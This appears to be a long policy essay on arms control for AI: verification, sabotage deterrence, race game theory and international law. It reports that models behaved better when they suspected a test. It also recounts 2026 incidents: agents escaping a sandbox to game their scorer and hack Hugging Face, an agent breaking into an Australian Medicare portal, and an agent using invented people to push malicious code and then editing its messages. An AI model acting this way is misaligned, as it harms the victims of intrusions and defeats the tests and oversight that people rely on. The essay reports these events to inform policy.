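AI could increase the risk that verification exposes sensitive information, because better analysis extracts more from the same data. Routine compliance reports might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and a rival could store the reports until it had better tools to analyse them.

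Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitors should be able to separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept. The neutron detector did this well because it let inspectors check the number of warheads without learning how the missile worked. Daley says nobody has shown that this kind of monitoring would work for computing against a hostile state.

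The strength of an agreement's verification appears to depend more on politics than on the danger of the weapon. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START received 59, the 1987 missile treaty 54, and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. They attribute the outliers mainly to the political conditions during negotiations, and they find that agreements between two equals tend to have stronger verification than agreements among many states. The scores come from a two-day workshop, and the researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little, but a gap as large as the one between 54 and 19 is more informative.

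According to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), writers on AI also tend to confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear activities really are civilian. Under a bilateral treaty, each party judges whether the other is keeping to agreed limits, using methods the two have negotiated.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need the second kind, at least at first, because neither has accepted full IAEA safeguards on its own nuclear activities. Panda and McKeon say that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles have been political. They expect the same for AI.

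The technical work still has value. Daley mentions a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Their work allowed governments to adopt those methods on short notice. But two decades is a long time for AI, and Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing that begin before governments have fixed their negotiating positions.

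### Honest declarations that turn out wrong

Arms control verification lets a government prove to others something it already knows. When inspectors looked into a canister at Votkinsk, the Soviet officials beside them knew which missile it held. Coe and Vaynman's model likewise assumes that a state knows whether it is arming, and that only its rival has to find out.

Arms control verification works for AI when the issue is a state's conduct, such as whether it trained a model as it declared. An agreement might also include a promise about how a system will behave, and the state making the promise may not know whether it is true.

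Suppose a government promises that none of its AI agents will break into other people's computers. Its laboratories test a model carefully and find no sign of such behaviour. The government declares the results, and foreign inspectors confirm that the tests were genuine and that the tested model is the one in use. Two months later, one of the agents breaks into a hospital's network to finish a task. Although the government was honest about its own conduct, it was wrong about how the system would behave.

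This is inadvertent non-compliance, a breach that the responsible party did not intend and perhaps did not know about. Accidental breaches also occurred under older arms control agreements, but a government could often have prevented them by checking its equipment and records more carefully, whereas in this example the records were correct.

Chip monitoring would catch some breaches of this kind. For example, an agent might use spare capacity in a declared data centre for work nobody had ordered. The developer's declaration would then be false without the developer knowing it, and the sensors might show more computing than the declaration accounted for. Learning of this discrepancy would be at least as useful to the developer as to the inspectors.

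But the sensors would show the same gap if the government had lied or someone had made a mistake in the records. To find out which had happened, inspectors would have to examine the system's logs, interview staff and perhaps see the model itself, the kind of access governments are most reluctant to give.

If the government refused inspection, its rivals would probably assume it was in violation. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear nonproliferation. This rule makes sense when the inspected government knows the facts, because a government with nothing to hide can usually clear itself by letting inspectors in. A government that has lost track of its own system can't clear itself so easily, and it may have other secrets in the same building, as Iraq did.

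### When a system recognises a test

A promise about an AI system's behaviour is only as good as the evidence for it, which mostly comes from tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

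However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

A few weeks later, Anthropic reported a related result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent the model's suspicion of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. These models are now old, but Rendall and colleagues still described the problem in 2026.

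Recognising a test can also make a system look less safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulated crises in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A model that takes such a scenario for a game might behave worse in it than it would in a real crisis. In either case, the test measures the system's behaviour when it thinks it is being tested, rather than its behaviour the rest of the time, which is what an agreement covers.

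For an agreement, the more worrying error is passing a system that has a banned property. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 AI systems have the property, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 80% of the systems with the property, 920 systems pass, and 20 of these, or about 2.2%, have it. If detection falls to 40% because the systems recognise the test, 960 pass, and 60 of these have the property. Each passing system gets the same certificate as before, but the chance that it has the property is now about 6.3%, nearly three times as high.

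Repeating a test normally helps. Three independent tests that each caught 40% of the systems with the property would miss only about 22 of the 100, which would bring the remaining risk back down to about 2.3%. But a system that recognises one test may well recognise the other two, in which case the extra tests would add very little.

Inspectors would also struggle to find out whether the true detection rate was 80% or 40%. In 1989, the American team could calibrate its neutron detector on missiles that both sides knew to be SS-20s and SS-25s. AI researchers can train a model to have a banned property and see whether a test catches it. But such a model may be easier to catch than one that acquired the property by accident, so a test that does well on the first might not do well on the second.

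Plutonium's emissions do not change when someone measures them, and a model's weights also stay the same during a test. The ideal instrument would detect the banned property directly from the weights, as a neutron detector counts warheads through the canister wall. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to work out how the numbers in a model produce its behaviour, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. They contrast this with arms control, where trained people can check a physical measurement against an objective standard.

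Governments could respond by promising only what they can control. A government could promise to run certain tests, filter the system's outputs, and stop deployment if it finds a particular kind of problem, rather than guarantee that the system will never attack anyone. Baker and colleagues write most of their sample rules in this form. Inspectors can verify such promises with the methods described above. As with limits on training, a government can keep these promises whether or not the system obeys it. But it could keep every promise and still release a dangerous system, since the tests might miss the danger.

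Monitoring a system in ordinary use would reduce this gap, because the system would have fewer cues that it is being tested. Inspectors could review a random sample of real customer sessions. If they found no violation in 1,000 sessions, they could be 95% confident that violations occurred in fewer than about 3 sessions in 1,000. But a service with a million sessions a day could still have nearly 3,000 violations daily, and a serious attack needs only one. Reviewing more sessions would make the estimate more precise but expose more private conversations and trade secrets to the inspectors.

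The inspected government would have its own reason to want the results of such monitoring, because they might reveal something about its AI systems that its own laboratories had missed. Soviet officials, by contrast, learned nothing from the American neutron readings about what was in their canisters.

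## Incentives: why states would accept limits if the winner might lose control

Verification only helps governments that want an agreement. Washington and Moscow could bargain over nuclear weapons because each believed the other controlled its arsenal and could therefore keep its promises.

The state that wins a race for superintelligence may be unable to control the system it builds. Its rivals have to fear that it could use the system against them or lose control of it, and losing control would endanger the winner too. Some writers expect rivals to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Others think each state would hold back for its own sake if it could trust the others to do the same.

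### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Their argument runs as follows:

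1. A state that built a superintelligence and controlled it could dominate all the others.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger all the others too.
3. So rivals have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.
4. They can stop it, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.
5. A government that understands this will not make a bid for dominance.

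Because of step 3, a rival does not need to know whether the developer could control the system. The threat also applies before the system exists. MAIM, like a limit on training, therefore requires governments to command their own laboratories but does not require them to control the superintelligence.

The threatened attacks escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its data centres underground, because these would take three to five times as long to build and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

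"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists by default, but that governments should act to keep it stable. They should tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to remain vulnerable to each other. The standoff would be temporary, and once relations had improved, several states could jointly supervise a slow and cautious development of superintelligence.

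Threats don't deter everyone, so the strategy also includes nonproliferation measures aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would license and track every advanced chip. Developers would protect their weights, filter dangerous requests and check who their customers are. States would agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose securing model weights against a superpower, because that could take years and drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. If China can steal the weights, an American monopoly is also less likely, which suits a strategy of deterrence. But each theft gives the same system to another state that may be unable to control it.

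### Where loss of control enters the strategy

Much of *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI as an instrument. A nation with sole possession of superintelligence, in its comparison, might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Its answer on how to prevent an erosion of control begins with the rule that AI systems are "tools controlled by humans, not independent actors". This is something Hendrycks and colleagues want to bring about, since they also describe three ways in which it could fail:

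- People could come to depend on automation so heavily that they could no longer afford to switch it off.
- Someone could release a capable agent without safeguards.
- Fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, could outrun its safeguards. If people ran one at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

In their strategy, deterrence is meant to prevent the recursion, and nonproliferation is meant to prevent the release of agents. To guard against dependence, they propose better forecasting and a legal duty of loyalty for AI agents.

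The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this scheme well. A company's test is not the kind of project a rival would threaten to sabotage, and no terrorist had obtained the agents. Hendrycks and colleagues describe safeguards that would have been relevant, such as cutting a system off from outside networks and monitoring it. But a developer has to choose to apply them, and neither the threat of sabotage nor chip tracking makes it do so.

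### Whether the threat would work

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop a rival's AI programme. They cite others with doubts, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

One difficulty is knowing when to attack, because a bid for superintelligence, unlike a missile launch, may look like ordinary progress. Automated AI research is one possible red line, but Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, because developers rely so heavily on AI coding agents. A rival would have to pick a point in a gradual progression and persuade everyone else that it was the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining the thresholds is an open-ended problem, and they want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services.

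The attacker also has to know what the other side is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in a phone or a messaging app is enough to spy on most AI companies. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, since AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and assessments of its abilities are often wrong. If projects come to need less hardware, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether the project complied. Both governments would then have to trust the inspecting system, whose behaviour is as hard to certify as any other AI system's.

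Secrecy causes another problem. Because training is unpredictable, a saboteur can pass off an attack as a software fault. This is meant to be an advantage of the strategy, but the strategy also only works if it is common knowledge that each side is ready to attack. If a government blames its own engineers for a failed training run, it does not learn that its rival is willing to stop it.

Timing could be a worse problem. If automated research sped up progress tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A developer could make two and a half years' worth of progress in the three months a rival might take to confirm its suspicions. A rival that attacked early might hit a harmless project, but if it waited, the developer might already have copied the weights elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments prepare by gathering intelligence and stockpiling ways to attack.

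Sabotage might even make loss of control more likely. Poisoned data or altered weights could leave the rival with a capable model that behaves less predictably, and the rival might not know that anything was wrong with it. The strategy assumes that a saboteur can leave the rival with a disappointing model instead.

The last worry is escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk war to stop the rival gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The threat of attack could therefore be too weak early on and too dangerous later. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks should make physical strikes unnecessary and that a clear escalation ladder prevents states from misreading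 each other. They also say they are describing a form of deterrence, not advocating attacks, but this is only partly convincing because they recommend that states expand their means of attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the premises of people who favour a race and argue that the same premises count against it. They do not defend the premises themselves:

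1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival.

A rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The racing state could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. The second premise implies that they would understand the stakes, and the data centres would be too large to hide. If rivals thought they could still win, the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

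The premises also make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its maker's army if it escaped control. A state could gain a decisive lead only if its system improved very fast, because rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and the race encourages developers to spend that time on capability instead.

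Even a controlled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it, because the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. In the United States, that could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They therefore say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

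The argument is strong against anyone who holds both premises. It has less force against someone who expects AI to bring large but not decisive advantages, because that person has less reason to fear a preventive attack or the sudden leap in ability. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing still looks rational. The United States believes there is a 10% chance it will lose control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a catastrophe, it builds.

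### A worked example

A simple game can show how much states' willingness to accept limits depends on the risk of losing control. The game and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of these papers.

Two states can each build a superintelligence or hold back. Sole success is worth W to the builder, and joint restraint is worth R to each state. If the builder loses control, the catastrophe costs both states D. When the chance of losing control is p, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD on average. That is less than R if:

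p > (W − R) / (W + D)

With W = 10, R = 6 and D = 90, the threshold is 4%. Below it, each state gains by building even when it is certain the other will hold back. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. The 4% threshold is about 13,000 times as high.

Above 4%, a state that trusts the other should hold back. Now suppose the states don't trust each other, a state left behind gains nothing, two racing states are equally likely to finish first, and p is the same whichever state finishes.

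| Chance of losing control | Value of building alone | Value to each if both hold back | Value to each if both build | Value of holding back while the other builds | Confidence in the other's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 6 | 3.1 | −1.8 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 5.0 | 6 | 0.25 | −4.5 | 83% |
| 10% | 0 | 6 | −4.5 | −9 | 43% |
| 20% | −10 | 6 | −14 | −18 | 20% |

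At a 10% risk, both states do much better if both hold back than if both race. But a state that expects its rival to build will still prefer to race, because its payoff is −4.5 if it races and −9 if it stands aside. Mutual racing is therefore still an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. The same is true even at 20%. As the risk rises, each state needs less assurance that its rival will hold back, but it still needs some.

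Much also depends on how leaders view defeat. If they think losing the race to a rival is as bad as the catastrophe, the confidence they need at a 10% risk rises from 43% to 88%. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

Racing could also change the game by raising the risk of losing control. If that risk is 10% for a lone builder but more than about 15% when two states race, each state should hold back regardless of what the other does. If the figures are 2% for a lone builder and more than about 7% for a race, the game becomes Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other swerves. Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Chicken describes the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because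 the players can crash through miscalculation or accident.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In this game the two states are equally capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one of them to be ahead. Their model, published as a preprint, rests on these premises:

- Two self-interested states each choose once between racing and pausing.
- If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state is slower but completely safe.
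- A safe win is worth 1. The catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1.
- The more capable state is more likely to win, but luck also matters, because nobody knows how or whether superintelligence can be built.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states with little technical uncertainty, the model's formulas imply that a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, a state pauses even if its rival races. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less.

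When one state is well ahead, it may pause while its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both states choose the same policy, Subversion occurs for values of C between about 1 and 3.7. The leader is likely to win anyway and prefers to do so safely, while the follower's best hope is to cut corners on safety.

In the worked example, the catastrophe is nine times as bad as sole success is good, a ratio just above 8.9, yet neither state would hold back alone. The results differ because in Roussel and colleagues' model a state that pauses can still win, and any win after a pause is safe. They assume, in effect, that enough time and care will make superintelligence controllable. If nobody finds out how to control it, a pause cannot end in a safe win, and the only reason for restraint would be what states keep by not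 building it.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. In their model, states know exactly how far ahead or behind they are, agree on the cost of a catastrophe, and each act as a single player, although a government facing an election may choose differently from one that looks decades ahead.

### Whether leaders believe in the risk

Rendall and colleagues assume less about what victory would bring. They argue that only one side can win a race and that it might not be the United States. In their view, a race would also make war more likely, because it would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and make them fear being overtaken. They add that it would increase the risk of losing control, because an unsafe system is quicker to build than a safe one and the least cautious developer may finish first. Finally, they argue that China does not yet appear to be racing,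 so the United States could bring about the race it fears.

One recommendation is that states share research on AI safety, as the United States shared information about permissive action links with the Soviet Union. Sharing does not depend on trust, because each state benefits if its rival is less likely to lose control. But reducing the risk without eliminating it could weaken restraint. In the worked example, cutting the risk from 10% to 2% raises the value of building alone from 0 to 8, more than the 6 from joint restraint. The two states would then race, and each would get 3.1, which is much better than racing at the higher risk but worse than joint restraint.

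All of these arguments for restraint require leaders to believe that they could lose control, and President Trump's statements of September 2026 give little sign that he believes this. He declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and everyone else. In the game's terms, he was talking about the value of winning, not the chance of catastrophe. Kluth thinks Trump sees the American lead as a reason not to slow down, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lead is a reason to pause because the leader has less to gain from cutting corners.

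Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the risk. They cite letters by experts, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But Trump has since revoked Biden's order, so this trend can reverse when the government changes. And the polls measure the views of voters, who would not decide whether to accept limits.

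There is less evidence about Chinese leaders. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" have promoted almost all of the talk of such a race. In 2025, the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, but that was a company's plan rather than the government's. Kluth assumes that Beijing cannot slow down while it is behind. If China is holding back, its leaders may fear losing control, doubt that superintelligence is possible, or lack the chips. Of these reasons, only the fear of losing control would still lead them to hold back once they had the chips and saw that superintelligence was within reach.

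The two governments would also have to judge the risk similarly. Suppose one leader puts it at 2% and the other at 10%. With the payoffs above, the first builds whatever the other does. The second would prefer joint restraint but builds too, expecting the first to build. An agreement therefore depends on the more confident leader, even if the more cautious one is right. Inspectors could not solve this, because the confident leader would want to build even if they verified the other side's restraint.

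Disbelief would also undermine MAIM. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. Such disbelief makes a preventive attack less likely, but a government will not threaten sabotage to prevent a danger it does not take seriously. Evidence from real accidents might bring the two governments' estimates closer if they shared it, for instance through the incident channel that the United States announced after the September 2026 summit with China.

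## Actions nobody ordered: incidents, responsibility and accident agreements

By the autumn of 2026, governments could judge the risk from several real accidents. The fullest accounts concern three cases in which AI agents did things nobody had ordered: OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and agents at a British government institute tried to deceive strangers on the internet.

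### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software. To see the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems, and copied private data and code. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

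Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, also investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

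OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. The investigators took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from cuts they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

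Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network started an internal investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found signs that their agents were the intruder, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that there had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July other staff discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. The staff shut it down, closed the gaps they found and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.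 The agents got out through a different gap the next day.

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, though nobody knew it at the time. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, a task that TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) describes as part of an internal evaluation of the model's abilities. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

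Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it retrieved public and non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

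OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about the delay and the choice of mailbox.

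### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses for these tests. It did 122 runs with seven models, and in each run the agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It expected them to attack only the simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

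In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, the users the agent had contacted and other affected parties. It is working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation and has asked METR for an independent review.

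### How much the incidents prove

All of this happened during tests, and the operators had removed safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove. OpenAI says the protections around its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

The harm was also limited. The Hugging Face attack was the worst of the three, and the company lost private data and had to do a large clean-up. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

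The operators could also stop their systems once they knew what was happening, which took AISI an hour. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests soon after the alert of 19 July and all use of the experimental model by 25 July, although it found a related version still running on 29 July. None of the operators had to deal with a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers. So the incidents were failures of command, and in the Hugging Face case the barriers failed too, but none was a loss of control in the strict sense.

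The British figures do not give a reliable rate either. Both actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's, or about 21% of its 43 runs. But those nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also cannot tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional.

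Nobody had asked the Medicare agent to attack anything. It was looking up health spending, and after one website refused to give it some data, it broke into another. This case is harder to dismiss than the Hugging Face and British incidents, which a sceptic could attribute to agents that were told to attack software and carried on beyond the limits of their exercises.

It is also harder to dismiss an incident because it happened in testing when the concern is arms control rather than consumer safety. Developers use their most capable models internally before release, often with fewer restrictions, and a government worried about a rival's AI would be most concerned about those models.

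### Whose act was it?

In international law, attribution means deciding whether an act counts as the act of a particular state. Security experts use the same word for tracing an attack to a computer or a group, which may be easy even when the legal question is hard.

The main rules are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them. A state is responsible when an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The breach need not be intentional unless the obligation makes intent a condition.

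The acts of a state's organs, such as its ministries, police and armed forces, count as acts of the state. Under Article 7 this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. In an early example from 1914, Mexican officers demanded money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a French citizen in Mexico, and shot him dead when he did not pay. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the men had acted as officers and used the powers of their position. By the same reasoning, if a colonel fired a nuclear missile against orders, the launch would be his country's act.

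AISI is part of the British government, so its incident comes closest to Article 7. An AI agent is neither an official nor a ministry, and the commission did not have AI agents in mind. A lawyer could treat the agent as a tool and its conduct as that of the officials who ran the test, or compare the agent to an officer who exceeded his orders. In either case, the conduct would be attributed to the United Kingdom, even though an American company made the model.

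Britain would be responsible only if it had also broken an obligation to another state, and lying to a private software developer may not qualify. The British government also takes a narrow view of the law. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that international law has no separate rule against violating another country's sovereignty through computer networks.

A government might instead plead force majeure, the defence that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. Article 23 rules this out if the state's conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A government that had switched off a model's safeguards and connected the model to the internet would have trouble showing that it had done neither.

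A private company's acts, by contrast, ordinarily do not count as acts of its state. Under Article 8 they do if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for this. In 1986 it found that the United States had trained, equipped and financed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. It still did not treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States had controlled the operations in which they occurred.

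The intrusion into the Medicare portal was very probably not legally an act of the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing suggests that the US government asked for research on Australian health spending. The question hardly arises in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American.

Due diligence fills part of this gap. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships.

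Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks, and a UN group of experts in 2015 included it only among voluntary norms. The duty also fits AI accidents poorly, because it depends on what the state knew or should have known. Albania could see its own coast, but a government that does not require AI companies to report accidents will often learn of them late or never, which makes it harder to blame. A state also meets the duty by taking reasonable precautions, even if they fail.

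Public ownership would close the gap. If the US government took over the leading laboratories, as some people who compare AI to nuclear weapons propose, an AI agent's break-in at a foreign ministry would probably count as an act of the United States under the logic of Article 7. The victim would have a clear claim to compensation, but also a stronger case for retaliating over something the US government had not chosen and perhaps had not noticed.

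### The Medicare case between rivals

Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister could take his complaint directly to the head of the company. Suppose instead that the portal had belonged to China and everything else had happened on the same dates.

The agent enters the portal on day 0. Chinese security staff notice it that night and trace it to a leading American AI company. Beijing asks Washington for an explanation. Washington truthfully replies that it knows nothing, but it would say the same if it had ordered the intrusion. OpenAI cannot help, because it does not learn of the intrusion until day 54.

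OpenAI then knows what happened but doesn't tell China until day 84. The delay looked like poor management in the real case, but a rival government would see it as a cover-up, particularly if Washington had learned of the intrusion in the meantime and also kept quiet.

Under international law, China could not treat the intrusion as an American act without evidence that American officials had ordered or controlled it. It could accuse Washington of failing to exercise due diligence, but it would have to show that Washington knew or should have known about the intrusion. Without a responsible state, China would have no right to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps to make a state stop a violation and repair the damage. If China took them and had misjudged the case, it would itself be breaking the law.

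The Chinese government would probably not wait for a legal opinion before responding. It could copy files from an American health agency, since international law does not clearly forbid spying. American officials would then see a deliberate intrusion, and might not believe it was a response to one that nobody had ordered.

A warning before the victim finds out would help a good deal, because governments rarely report their own spying. Suppose Chinese analysts at first consider an accident and an ordered intrusion equally likely, and believe that Washington would report half of its companies' accidents but only 1% of its own spying. A warning would raise the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 50% to 98%, while discovering the intrusion without a warning would lower it to about 34%.

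So the more reliably a warning system works in general, the more suspicious silence becomes, even when it is innocent, as it was for the first 54 days in this example.

### Earlier agreements on accidents

Arms control has dealt with unintended events before, without first settling whose fault they were. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The weapon's owner would do everything possible to make it harmless or destroy it.

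The agreement also required each side to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of war. A government therefore had to report things it had detected but could not explain, as well as its own accidents. Urgent messages would go over the hotline that the two governments had set up in 1963.

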